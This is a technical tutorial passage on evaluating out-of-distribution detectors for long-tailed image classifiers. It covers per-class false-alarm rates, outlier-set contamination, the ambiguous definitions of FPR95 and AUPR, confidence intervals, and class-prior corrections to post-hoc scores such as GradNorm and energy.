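Published results for out-of-distribution detectors usually pool all the known classes into one figure. A detector can wrongly reject half the inputs from a rare class and barely change that figure, so anyone who cares about that class has to test it separately. Choosing the test inputs is most of the work, because the class mix and the type of outlier can change the result more than the choice of detector.

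### The in-distribution test set

Suppose a test set has 900 inputs from head classes, 90 from medium-sized classes and 10 from tail classes. The detector rejects 2% of the head inputs, 10% of the medium ones and 50% of the tail ones. That makes 18 + 9 + 5 = 32 false alarms in 1,000 inputs, a pooled rate of 3.2%. The average of the three group rates is 20.7%.

Both figures are correct. The pooled rate predicts how many false alarms an operator will have to check if inputs arrive in the same proportions once the detector is in use. The average gives ten tail inputs the same total weight as 900 head inputs, so it is closer to a measure of fairness between groups. Neither figure shows that the detector rejects half of the tail inputs.

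The usual benchmarks, including those of Wang and colleagues, have balanced test sets, so the pooled false-alarm rate equals the average of the per-class rates. Balanced test sets are a sensible default for research on rare classes, and they contain far more tail images than long-tailed test sets of the same size.

An average false-alarm rate can still hide large differences between classes. Outlier exposure has a rate of about 34.7% on CIFAR10-LT, which could mean that all ten classes have a rate of 34.7%, or that seven have a rate of 20% and three have a rate of 69%.

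It is better to measure each class separately and do the weighting afterwards. With one threshold for all classes, the overall false-alarm rate is

$$\text{FA} = \sum_y w_y\, \text{FA}_y$$

where $\text{FA}_y$ is the false-alarm rate on class $y$ and $w_y$ is the share of that class among in-distribution inputs. Equal weights give the benchmark figure, and the class shares expected in use give the workload. Someone who later learns that a tail class is more common than expected can recompute the total without a new test. This only works if the test images of each class resemble the ones the system will meet.

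It is hard to find enough tail images to test on in a real long-tailed dataset. If a random split sends a fifth of the data to the test set, a class with five images gets one test image. Setting aside a fixed number per class helps, but it takes training images from the classes that have the fewest. Collecting new tail images just for testing is often worth the expense. Images of the same animal or patient should all go in either the training set or the test set, since a detector will easily accept a near-copy of a training image. This matters most for tail classes, where all the images may come from a few individuals.

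The labels in the test set also need checking. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling effort had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. They found that 655 show something outside those classes, 962 show a known class, and 980 are too ambiguous to decide. The 655 outliers are only 1.3% of the validation set, but each class has just 50 validation images, so correctly rejecting one mislabelled image can add two percentage points to that class's apparent false-alarm rate.

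Images of known classes taken under changed conditions are best kept as a separate group. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, reports such images, including brain scans from a different machine and surgical video with smoke in it, apart from both the ordinary test images and the outliers. Mixing them into the main test set would make it impossible to tell whether a detector rejects images because their class is rare or because the scanner is unfamiliar.

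### The outlier test set

Researchers distinguish near outliers, which resemble the known classes in content or style, from far outliers, which usually differ in both. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the animals and objects in CIFAR-100 are near outliers and photographs of house numbers are far outliers. The table gives results from Wang and colleagues for outlier exposure and their own method, PASCL, both trained on CIFAR10-LT and averaged over six runs. False alarms are the percentage of in-distribution images rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Accuracy is the percentage of accepted in-distribution images that the classifier labels correctly.

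| Outliers | AUROC, OE | False alarms, OE | Accuracy on accepted, OE | AUROC, PASCL | False alarms, PASCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.10 | 16.15 | 81.33 | 96.63 | 12.18 |
| Textures | 92.59 | 25.10 | 84.52 | 93.16 | 23.26 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 91.35 | 27.86 | 85.49 | 93.17 | 26.40 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 90.07 | 34.04 | 87.07 | 91.43 | 33.40 |
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 86.14 | 47.78 | 91.19 | 87.14 | 47.69 |
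| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 83.40 | 56.96 | 94.56 | 84.43 | 57.27 |
| Average | 89.77 | 34.65 | 87.36 | 90.99 | 33.36 |

The false-alarm rate of outlier exposure ranges from 16% to 57% depending on the outlier set, while switching to PASCL lowers the average by 1.3 points. About half of that improvement comes from the house-number images. On Tiny ImageNet the two methods are practically level, and on CIFAR-100 PASCL has slightly more false alarms, although its AUROC is a point higher. The average weights all six sets equally, so the results on Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are more informative for someone who expects near outliers.

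Whether an outlier is near or far also depends on the class. Buses and tractors are near outliers for trucks but far ones for frogs. A test aimed at tail classes needs outliers that resemble those classes, since images of house numbers are unlikely to reveal that a detector confuses trucks with other vehicles.

Another kind of outlier shares its background with a known class. Liu, Fu and colleagues tested such outliers on a model that tells water birds from land birds, using photographs of scenes without the birds. PASCL had an AUROC of 79.0% on these photographs, lower than on any of the six sets above. The known classes were also different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a detector may accept an image with a familiar background even when the usual subject is missing.

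#### Known classes among the outliers

If an outlier set contains images of the known classes, they can distort a result considerably, and the effect differs between metrics. The SC-OOD benchmark separates out these images for the CIFAR models.

Suppose 10% of an outlier set consists of in-distribution images that score like any other in-distribution image. A detector with a true AUROC of 95% will appear to have $0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 50 = 90.5\%$, because it can do no better than chance at separating those images from other in-distribution images. The false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the outlier set rises much more. Only 90 of every 100 images in the set are real outliers, so even a perfect detector must reject five of the ten in-distribution images to reach 95. At that threshold, it would reject about half of all in-distribution images. Below 5% contamination,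 this minimum false-alarm rate disappears, although the result is still too pessimistic.

If the outlier set contains in-distribution images from tail classes, mislabelling them as outliers can raise a bad detector's score. For example, a detector that wrongly rejects trucks is scored as correct on every truck in the outlier set.

Several outlier sets for ImageNet have the same problem. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc scores on a strong image classifier. For each outlier set, they report the lowest share of outliers that any score missed when 95% of in-distribution images were accepted. This share averaged 22.6% across eleven uncleaned sets, ranging from 1.2% to 48.2%, and was 12.2% on a combination of cleaned samples from those sets. The cleaned collection doesn't draw equally on the eleven sets, so contamination may not explain the whole gap. The 48.2% was for a set of 50,000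 images, apparently the one Wang and colleagues built for ImageNet-LT. They chose outlier classes whose names differ from those of the known classes, but the pictures can still contain known objects.

Cleaning can also produce a harder test. The 655 outliers that Rozumnyi and colleagues found in the ImageNet validation set had originally passed a human check as members of known classes. More than half belong to a close relative of their assigned class, such as another breed or species. The same classifier missed at least 65.0% of them with each of the 21 scores. These images are hard partly because of how they were selected, so 65% does not estimate how often the detector would miss outliers in general.

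Relabelling a whole outlier set takes a lot of work. Inspecting only the outliers that the detector accepts finds errors quickly, since most of the contamination will be there, but it removes the labelling mistakes that hurt this detector and leaves the ones that hurt others. For comparing detectors, it is better to inspect a random sample or all the images that any of the detectors accepted. Two people should label each image independently, because annotators can disagree. Earlier ImageNet annotators had marked 474 images as belonging to no class, but Rozumnyi and colleagues judged that 197 of them did contain an object from one of the classes.

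#### Overlap with the auxiliary outliers

A detector trained with auxiliary outliers should be tested on different outliers. The two sets can overlap in their classes and sources as well as in exact copies. The training and test outliers for ImageNet-LT have no classes in common, but the separation is weaker on the CIFAR benchmarks. CIFAR-100, a test set for CIFAR10-LT, is a labelled subset of the web image collection that supplies the auxiliary outliers, so removing duplicates still leaves images of the same kinds of things from the same source.

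Auxiliary outliers can also contain images of the known classes, and tail classes are the most vulnerable to this. In the batches described earlier, 256 images from CIFAR10-LT include about one truck. If only 0.4% of the 256 auxiliary images also show trucks, the model is trained on as many trucks labelled as outliers as trucks labelled correctly. One airplane among the outliers would hardly matter, because the batch has 103 labelled airplanes. It is therefore worth searching the auxiliary images for tail classes before attributing a high false-alarm rate to class imbalance.

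#### Gains that disappear with a new outlier dataset

Some detectors fit part of their score to example outliers after the classifier is trained. Researchers usually test these detectors on other images from the same outlier dataset. Lee and Kang (2026) found in *Dataset identity, not novelty* that this test can greatly overstate performance, because the score may be fitted to features specific to that dataset.

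Both protocols split each outlier dataset in half. The usual one fits the score on one half and tests it on the other. The stricter one uses the same test half but fits the score only on the other outlier datasets. The table compares the AUROC of a linear score fitted to the network's features with that of a distance-based score that uses no example outliers.

| Known classes | No outliers used | Fitted, same outlier dataset | Fitted, new outlier dataset |
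|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.13 | 98.91 | 91.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.84 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On CIFAR-100, fitting appears to add almost 14 points, but it lowers the result by six when the outliers come from a new source. On ImageNet, about a quarter of the apparent gain remains. The number of fitted parameters does not explain the difference. Lee and Kang kept the same 13 inputs while enlarging a network from 13 parameters to about 540,000, and its result on new datasets changed by only 0.3 points. The gap was larger when the score could depend on which class an image was close to, presumably because each outlier dataset is close to a different set of classes.

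Choosing a single constant on the benchmark's validation dataset showed no such inflation, so ordinary tuning of that kind seems safe. The experiments used models trained on balanced classes and fitted the scores after training, so the effect may be larger or smaller for long-tailed training with auxiliary outliers. The long-tailed CIFAR benchmarks already avoid the worst case, since most of their test outliers come from different datasets than the auxiliary outliers.

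The medical benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues show how this can affect a comparison. Their best detector on near outliers, MDSEns, combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers and has an average AUROC of 96.1%, against 80.7% for the next best detector. But its layer weights are fitted by regression on examples that include outliers, and these validation outliers come from the same near-outlier datasets as the test images. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute much of its success to differences in imaging conditions. MDSEns did much worse on cells from the same scanner and institution as the training data, where only the cell type was new.

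### What the metrics say about rare classes

#### AUROC

AUROC compares a random outlier with a random in-distribution input, so it splits exactly by class:

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_y w_y\, \text{AUROC}_y$$

Here $\text{AUROC}_y$ compares the outliers with class $y$ alone, and $w_y$ is the share of class $y$ in the in-distribution test set. In the earlier test set of 900 head, 90 middle and 10 tail inputs, AUROCs of 97%, 90% and 60% for the three groups would give a pooled AUROC of 96.0%. Weighting the groups equally would give 82.3%. Even on the balanced CIFAR-10 test set, a drop from 95% to 65% on trucks lowers the pooled AUROC by only three points.

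AUROC doesn't depend on how many outliers the test set contains, but it averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. For example, PASCL gained a point of AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers without lowering its false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of them.

#### Area under the precision-recall curve

Precision and recall depend on whether outliers or in-distribution inputs count as positive. If outliers are positive, recall is the share of outliers that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of rejected inputs that are outliers. If in-distribution inputs are positive, recall is the share of them that the detector accepts, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages precision over all levels of recall. The two versions of AUPR can differ greatly, so a reported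 value is hard to interpret if readers don't know which inputs count as positive.

AUPR depends on the share of outliers in the test set. A detector that guesses at random gets an AUPR equal to that share, whereas its AUROC is always 50%. Suppose a detector catches 95% of outliers and wrongly rejects 25% of 10,000 in-distribution inputs. Its precision is 66% if the test set has 5,000 outliers and 93% if it has 35,000. This probably explains why, in Wang and colleagues' results, outlier exposure has a higher AUROC on textures than on Places365 (92.6% against 90.1%) but a much lower AUPR (83.3% against 95.2%). These benchmarks average AUPR over outlier sets of different sizes, so the average depends on the number of images in each set as well as the quality of the detector.

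Gutbrod and colleagues report the harmonic mean of the two versions, which is low if either version is low. If one is 90% and the other is 40%, the harmonic mean is 55%. This keeps the choice of positive side from inflating the score, but the score can still be high when the detector fails on a tail class. In the test set of 1,000 inputs, a detector that rejects all ten tail inputs can still accept up to 99% of in-distribution inputs.

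AUPR has also been difficult to reproduce. Liu, Fu and colleagues noticed that the ImageNet-LT results published for COCL, the method of Miao and colleagues, were inconsistent with those for PASCL, most of all in AUPR. They reran COCL from its released code before comparing the two.

#### The two meanings of FPR95

The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) means different things depending on which inputs count as positive. If outliers are positive, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. If in-distribution inputs are positive, it is the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

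The two error rates can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose in-distribution scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outlier scores follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of −1.29 catches 95% of outliers but rejects 90% of in-distribution inputs. A threshold of 1.64 accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs but misses 43% of outliers.

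Wang and colleagues define FPR95 as the false-alarm rate. Liu, Fu and colleagues describe it the other way round, but their table reprints Wang and colleagues' figures unchanged, including the 33.36% for PASCL, so at least one of the two descriptions must be wrong for those figures.

The accuracy figures support Wang and colleagues' definition. On CIFAR10-LT, outlier exposure classifies 74.5% of accepted images correctly when it rejects 1% of in-distribution images, and 78.9% when it rejects 10%. At the FPR95 threshold, accuracy ranges from 81% to 95% across outlier sets and rises with the reported FPR95, as expected if FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images rejected. If the threshold rejected only 5% of in-distribution images, accuracy would be the same for every outlier set and would lie between 74.5% and 78.9%. The new results of Liu, Fu and colleagues are comparable with the reprinted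 ones only if they also define FPR95 this way.

Other work is just as easy to misread. Gutbrod and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class but use the in-distribution data to set the threshold for FPR95. The software library `detectors` labels in-distribution inputs 1 and outliers 0, so its false positive rate at 95% is the fraction of outliers missed. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who maintain the OpenOOD benchmark, list confusing terminology among the problems that have made progress hard to track.

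A small artificial test can show whether a piece of code measures false alarms or missed outliers. In the test, 80 in-distribution inputs score 0, another 20 score 10, and 100 outliers score 5, with higher scores meaning more outlier-like. Catching the outliers also means rejecting the 20 in-distribution inputs that score 10, so a function that measures false alarms returns 20%. Accepting 95% of in-distribution inputs requires a threshold that also accepts every outlier, so a function that measures missed outliers returns 100%. If the code expects lower scores for outliers, the scores must be multiplied by −1 first.

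The choice of which rate to fix at 95% also matters for tail classes. When the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, the overall false-alarm rate is 5% by construction, and the metric doesn't show which classes the rejected inputs come from. If the test set had the class proportions of CIFAR10-LT, frogs, horses, ships and trucks would together make up 4.1% of it, so a detector could reject all of them and still accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. On a balanced test set, the rejected 5% could include half of all trucks. If the threshold is instead set to catch 95% of outliers, false alarms on tail classes do raise the measured rate, though only in proportion to those classes' share of the test set.

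#### Accuracy on accepted inputs

In the table of outlier sets above, the accuracy of outlier exposure on accepted images rises as the outliers get harder, from 81% with house numbers to 95% with CIFAR-100. The classifier is the same in both cases, but with CIFAR-100 the detector rejects 57% of in-distribution images, and the ones it still accepts are mostly easy.

Rejecting images from tail classes also inflates accuracy on the accepted images. Suppose half of the test images are from head classes, where the classifier is right 90% of the time, and half are from tail classes, where it is right 30% of the time. Overall accuracy is 60%. If the detector rejects a random 80% of the tail images and no head images, accuracy on the accepted images rises to 80%, although the classifier's predictions have not changed.

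The remedy is to count a rejected image as a failure and report, for each class, the share of images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. In the example, that share is 90% for the head and 6% for the tail. On ImageNet-LT, PASCL's accuracy on accepted images is 89.6%, but it rejects 87.5% of in-distribution images at the same threshold, so it accepts and correctly labels only about 11% of them.

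In the corresponding ImageNet-LT results, outlier exposure's accuracy on accepted images matches its false-alarm rate to two decimal places at three of the four thresholds that Wang and colleagues report (88.22%, 78.68% and 65.28%). This looks like a copying error, and the improvements they report for PASCL at those thresholds depend on these figures.

Gutbrod and colleagues replace accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for a class. They choose among trained models by the average F1 over classes, so a large class can't dominate the choice. This improves how they measure classification but doesn't change how they measure detection. Long-tailed studies often account for imbalance only when measuring classification. Udayangani (2025), for example, reports accuracy on CIFAR10-LT separately for head and tail classes, but gives AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 only for all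 classes together.

A per-class report for detection needs the false-alarm rate for each true class and the number of missed outliers by the label the classifier gave them. The second measure would show whether missed outliers accumulate in the head classes, as Liu, Fu and colleagues found. Both measures should use the single threshold the system will use, because a separate threshold for each class would hide the differences between classes.

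### How often outliers occur

Benchmarks contain thousands of outliers, while a system in use may rarely meet one. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs are outliers, the share of rejections that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\alpha\, \text{TPR}}{\alpha\, \text{TPR} + (1-\alpha)\, \text{FA}}$$

where TPR is the share of outliers caught and FA is the false-alarm rate. PASCL's average on CIFAR10-LT is 33.36% false alarms with 95% of outliers caught. With those two rates fixed, precision depends entirely on how common outliers are:

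| Outliers among all inputs | Outliers caught per 10,000 inputs | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 1,668 | 74% |
| 10% | 950 | 3,002 | 24% |
| 1% | 95 | 3,303 | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 3,333 | 0.3% |

If 1% of inputs are outliers, only about one in 36 rejected inputs would be an outlier. For half of the rejections to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1%. Rejection would still reduce the share of outliers from 1% of all inputs to less than 0.1% of the accepted ones. Whether that justifies losing a third of the legitimate inputs depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

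The 33.36% false-alarm rate comes from a balanced test set. In use, the rate should be weighted by the class shares the system will meet, and it may be lower if most inputs belong to head classes. In the three-group example, if 1% of inputs are outliers, the weighted rate of 3.2% gives a precision of 23%, while the unweighted average of 20.7% gives 4.4%. The weighted rate better predicts the workload, but it can be low even when half the tail inputs are wrongly rejected, so the tail group's rate has to be reported beside it.

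The share of outliers among real inputs, $\alpha$, is usually unknown in advance, and it can't be inferred from the share in a benchmark. Reporting precision for a few plausible values of $\alpha$ is therefore more useful than reporting a single AUPR. Checking a random sample of real inputs would give a direct estimate of $\alpha$. The sample would need to include accepted inputs, because checking only rejected ones would miss the outliers that the detector doesn't recognise.

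### Uncertainty in the results

A detector that rejects 5 of 20 tail images has an observed false-alarm rate of 25%, but the true rate could be very different. For $k$ rejections among $n$ images, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95% Wilson interval for 5 false alarms out of 20 images runs from about 11% to 47%. The textbook interval $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ is unreliable with so few images, and when there are no false alarms it shrinks to a single point at zero. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 20 still reaches 16%. Estimating a rate near 25% to within five percentage points requires almost 290 images of the class.

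For a false-alarm rate near 35%, the margin of error for a single class is about 3 points in CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class, 9 points in CIFAR-100, which has 100, and 13 points in ImageNet, which has 50. The observed rate for the worst class also tends to be too high. If all 100 classes in CIFAR-100 had a true rate of 35%, the highest observed rate would still be around 47% by chance. Grouping classes by their number of training images gives steadier estimates, provided the groups are fixed before anyone sees the results.

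Two detectors tested on the same 20 images need a paired comparison. If one rejects five images and the other rejects two of those five, their rejection rates are 25% and 10%, but they disagree on only three images. Even if neither detector were better, all three disagreements would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so the gap is weak evidence of an improvement.

The sample of outliers also adds uncertainty. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that when the threshold accepts a fixed share of in-distribution inputs, the standard error of the missed-outlier rate is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ outliers. For their 655 images, this limit is just under two percentage points. They confirmed it by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger outlier sets, which gave standard deviations between 1.4 and 1.8 points.

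The calculation treats the threshold as fixed. But a threshold set to catch 95% of outliers depends on the least outlier-like 5%, which is only 33 images in a set of 655. A bootstrap accounts for variation in the threshold by resampling the original test set with replacement, separately for each class and for the outliers. It resets the threshold for each new test set and records how much the per-class rates vary. Where several images come from one patient or camera, the bootstrap should resample patients or cameras instead of individual images, since images from the same source are not independent.

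Results also vary between training runs. Over six runs of PASCL on CIFAR10-LT, the false-alarm rate with house numbers as outliers had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 0.8 points for the average over all six outlier sets. A single run on a single outlier set can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is. For tail classes, repeating the training on the same images misses some of the variation, because a different selection of 50 trucks might produce a better or worse detector. Measuring this variation requires selecting new tail images for each run.

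None of these intervals accounts for new kinds of outliers. Testing on more house numbers would make the result for house numbers more precise, but it would not help estimate the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-100, which is 57%. Results for each outlier set should therefore be reported separately, even when the average has a small margin of error.

### Reporting checklist

- Give the number of training and test images for every class, and state how the class proportions in the test set compare with those expected in use.
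- Name each outlier set, say whether it is near or far and for which classes, and describe how you checked it for known classes.
- State where any auxiliary or tuning outliers came from, and test on at least one outlier dataset that played no part in training or tuning.
- Write out FPR95 in words, either as false alarms with 95% of outliers caught or as missed outliers with 95% of in-distribution inputs accepted. For AUPR, name the positive side and the number of inputs on each side.
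- At one common threshold, report for every class or group of classes the false-alarm rate and the share of inputs both accepted and correctly labelled. Count missed outliers by the label they received.
- Give the expected precision of rejections at several plausible outlier frequencies.
- Put an interval on every tail-class rate, with the number of images behind it, and report the spread over repeated training runs.

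## Scoring inputs with a model that is already trained

A post-hoc detector needs no retraining, so it is usually the easiest method to try on long-tailed data. Correcting a score computed from the classifier's outputs requires only the share of training data in each class, while distance scores also require the features of the training images. If the model's features don't separate a class such as trucks from outliers, no choice of score will separate them.

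### Why rare classes get small logits

The energy score depends on the size of the logits, and rare classes tend to get small ones. The logit of a class is the dot product of the feature vector and that class's weight vector in the final layer, plus a constant. Each training image pulls the weights of its own class towards its features and pushes the weights of every other class away, in proportion to the probability the model wrongly gave that class. In CIFAR10-LT, only 50 images pull the truck weights towards their features, while 12,356 push them away. Li, Cheung and Jiang (2023) conclude in *Feature-Balanced Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* that classes with more training images have longer weight vectors, and *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) reports the same pattern in trained networks.

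According to *A Survey of Deep Long-Tail Classification Advancements* (2024), the features of tail classes stray from their class centres, and the logits of test images shrink as their features move away from training features. A new image of a rare class, such as a truck photographed from an unfamiliar angle, can therefore get small logits for every class, which the energy score treats as the sign of an outlier.

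### Bringing the class prior into existing scores

MSP gives its most outlier-like score to a uniform prediction. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that a uniform prediction is the wrong reference point for a model trained on imbalanced data. They reason that if outlier images are independent of the known class labels, the probability of class $y$ given an outlier is $\pi_y$, the share of that class in the training data. The model's prediction for an outlier should then be the class prior.

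The theorem is weaker than it looks, because independence only means that an outlier image carries no information about the label of some other, known image. A network's output for the outlier still depends on the known classes it resembles, so a bus will still get a high probability for truck or automobile. The prior is a reasonable reference for an input with no recognisable features, because a classifier that follows Bayes' rule then outputs the class shares. But it would produce the same output for a truck that it completely failed to recognise.

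Jiang and colleagues propose two corrections. Replacement applies to scores that compare the prediction with a uniform distribution, and puts the prior in its place. With higher scores again meaning more outlier-like, MSP becomes

$$s(x) = -\max_c\,\big[p_c(x) - \pi_c\big]$$

They apply the same replacement to GradNorm, a score based on how strongly a uniform target would change the network's weights. For the weights of the final layer, GradNorm has a simple form:

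$$s_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = -\lVert h(x)\rVert_1 \sum_c \Big|p_c(x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big|$$

Here $\lVert h(x)\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The corrected version has $\pi_c$ instead of $1/K$.

Reweighting is for scores without an explicit uniform distribution, such as energy. It multiplies the original score by a weight that is close to zero when the prediction resembles the prior:

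$$s_{\text{new}}(x) = s(x)\,\big[1-\cos(p(x),\pi)\big]$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The formula works as intended only if $s(x)$ is negative, because a small weight then moves the score up towards zero. This is a weakness for energy, because adding a constant to every logit shifts the energy and, after reweighting, can change which inputs look most like outliers.

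The table shows the effect of both corrections on the earlier three-class example, which has training shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. It also adds an input that clearly belongs to the largest class. In the last three rows, higher values mean a more familiar input.

| | Head-class input | Rare-class input | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.99, 0.008, 0.002 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 |
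| Top probability (MSP) | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Largest $p_c-\pi_c$ | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Weight, $1-\cos(p,\pi)$ | 0.004 | 0.705 | 0.002 |

Both corrections move the rare-class input well above the outlier. They leave the head-class input barely above it, because even a predicted probability of 1 for the largest class exceeds that class's prior by only 0.10.

#### Results on ImageNet

Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet101 on the most imbalanced of seven long-tailed subsets of ImageNet. They tested it on four outlier sets: iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. The table gives averages in percent. Missed outliers are the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. ODIN is a variant of MSP that divides the logits by 1,000 before the softmax.

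| Score and correction | AUROC, original | AUROC, corrected | Missed outliers, original | Missed outliers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, replacement | 60.03 | 60.71 | 95.44 | 94.48 |
| MSP, reweighting | 60.03 | 64.08 | 95.44 | 90.20 |
| Energy, reweighting | 59.93 | 73.02 | 95.30 | 78.75 |
| ODIN, reweighting | 60.69 | 77.73 | 95.52 | 72.72 |
| GradNorm, replacement | 71.26 | 76.05 | 80.45 | 70.12 |

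The gains are large for everything except MSP, although the best detector still misses 70% of outliers.

ODIN's division by 1,000 makes all the probabilities nearly equal, and the plotted ODIN scores differ by only about 2% across all inputs. Multiplying them by the weight therefore gives almost the same ranking as the weight alone. Jiang and colleagues also tested the cosine similarity to the prior as a score by itself, and its AUROC of 77.65% was within 0.1 points of reweighted ODIN's.

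That similarity was unreliable. On ten new training sets with the same degree of imbalance but randomly chosen tail classes, its AUROC averaged about 65%, compared with 72% for uncorrected GradNorm and 75% for GradNorm with replacement. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat reweighted ODIN on these sets, but it would probably be just as unstable. They recommend trying replacement first, partly because it changes nothing when the classes are balanced.

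In the same experiments, Jiang and colleagues also trained on a balanced ImageNet subset with as many images in total as the imbalanced one, a control missing from Wang and colleagues' comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR10-LT. MSP, ODIN, energy and GradNorm all did better after balanced training, so the total amount of data doesn't explain the whole drop. The balanced subset had more images of the rare classes, though, so scarcity within those classes may still explain part of it.

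#### Head classes pay for some of the gain

Results by class size show how replacement affects GradNorm. Head classes here have more than 100 training images, and tail classes have fewer than 20. All figures are AUROC in percent.

| Outliers | Head, original | Head, corrected | Tail, original | Tail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 82.68 | 87.56 | 82.51 | 93.38 |
| SUN | 73.13 | 68.13 | 75.13 | 81.82 |
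| Places | 68.86 | 61.71 | 71.64 | 78.51 |
| Textures | 51.61 | 52.56 | 58.62 | 69.40 |

Tail classes gained 7 to 11 points on every outlier set, while head classes lost 5 points on SUN and 7 on Places. This pattern is consistent with the three-class example. If most inputs in deployment belong to head classes, the correction could increase the total number of errors.

Measured by AUROC, the detector initially separated outliers from tail-class images as well as from head-class images on iNaturalist, and better on the other three sets. But when Jiang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group to accept 95% of its images, the detector missed more outliers with the tail classes on all four sets. The least familiar 5% of tail images evidently had scores very similar to those of outliers, which had little effect on AUROC because it averages over all images.

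#### When the corrections help less

The corrections helped little with near outliers. For a model trained on imbalanced CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, reweighting raised energy's AUROC from 83.6% to 85.4%, but replacement lowered MSP's from 81.8% to 74.8%. GradNorm, the strongest uncorrected score in the ImageNet table, had an AUROC of 29% here. Correcting it for class shares raised that to 41%, which is still worse than guessing.

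The gain from reweighting also depends on how the classifier was trained. Jiang and colleagues found that reweighting the energy score raised AUROC from 61.7% to 79.2% on a network trained with LDAM, a loss that uses larger margins for rare classes. With CMO, a method that creates extra rare-class images, AUROC rose only from 58.3% to 60.0%. They did not test networks trained with logit adjustment, where subtracting the prior would correct for imbalance twice.

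The class counts in a downloaded model's training data may be unknown. Estimating the class distribution by averaging the model's predictions over its training images gave almost the same results as counting the labels, with an AUROC of 77.2% against 77.1% for GradNorm with replacement.

#### Dividing by the prior

Jiang and colleagues also tried dividing $p_c$ by the class share $\pi_c$ and using the largest ratio as the measure of familiarity. Average AUROC was 61.6%, slightly above MSP. The method did better than MSP on iNaturalist (82% against 64%) but worse on the two scene datasets (58% and 55%, against 67% on both for MSP).

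The odds formula suggests why, since the ratio $p_c/\pi_c$ is a term in the sum that defines $r(x)$, the factor that converts the odds from training class shares to equal class shares. This factor corrects an estimate of how familiar an input is, but it can't replace that estimate.

Energy offers a natural way to combine the two. If $\log \pi_c$ is subtracted from each logit before computing the energy, the definition of the softmax gives

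$$-\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)-\log\pi_c} = s_{\text{energy}}(x) - \log r(x) - \log K$$

Applying ordinary logit adjustment before computing the energy score thus makes exactly the correction from the odds formula, and the constant $\log K$ doesn't affect the ranking. In the three-class example, the adjustment moves the rare-class input 3.4 units further towards "familiar" than it moves the outlier. Unlike with reweighting, adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the ranking.

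Jiang and colleagues did not test this version, and there are reasons for caution. Energy from an ordinary classifier is only a rough substitute for the log-odds of being in-distribution, and an outlier that resembles a rare class gets the same boost as a real member of that class. Liu, Fu and colleagues found that their own correction helped less when applied after training than when learned during training.

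### A likelihood score with unequal priors

Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, remove some of the guesswork in the energy score by fixing the shape of the feature space. Their network scales each feature vector $z$ to length one during training, and each class has a mean direction $\mu_c$. The density of a class falls off exponentially as the angle to that direction grows, at a rate set by a temperature $\tau$. Their score, Intrinsic Likelihood (INK), is then the log-density of the input under the whole mixture of classes, up to a constant. With unequal class shares it becomes

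$$s_{\text{INK}}(x) = -\tau\log\sum_c \pi_c\, e^{\mu_c^\top z/\tau}$$

Computing the score takes no further training, but it requires a network trained with normalised features in the first place.

Burapacheep and Li tested the unequal version with only a very mild imbalance. They removed half the training images from five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and from ten of the hundred in CIFAR-100, for an imbalance ratio of 2. They compared INK with ASH, a method that edits the activations of a trained network. When each method accepted 95% of in-distribution inputs on CIFAR-10, INK missed 19.5% of far outliers and 34.4% of near outliers, while ASH missed 40.2% and 50.9%. INK also did better on average on CIFAR-100, although ASH missed slightly fewer outliers when they came from CIFAR-10.

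These results don't show that the class prior helped, because INK already beat ASH on balanced ImageNet and there is no comparison with INK without the prior. At the test temperature of 0.05, halving a class's size changes its term by the equivalent of $0.05\times\log 2\approx 0.035$ in cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. A 100-fold difference in class size would change it by 0.23.

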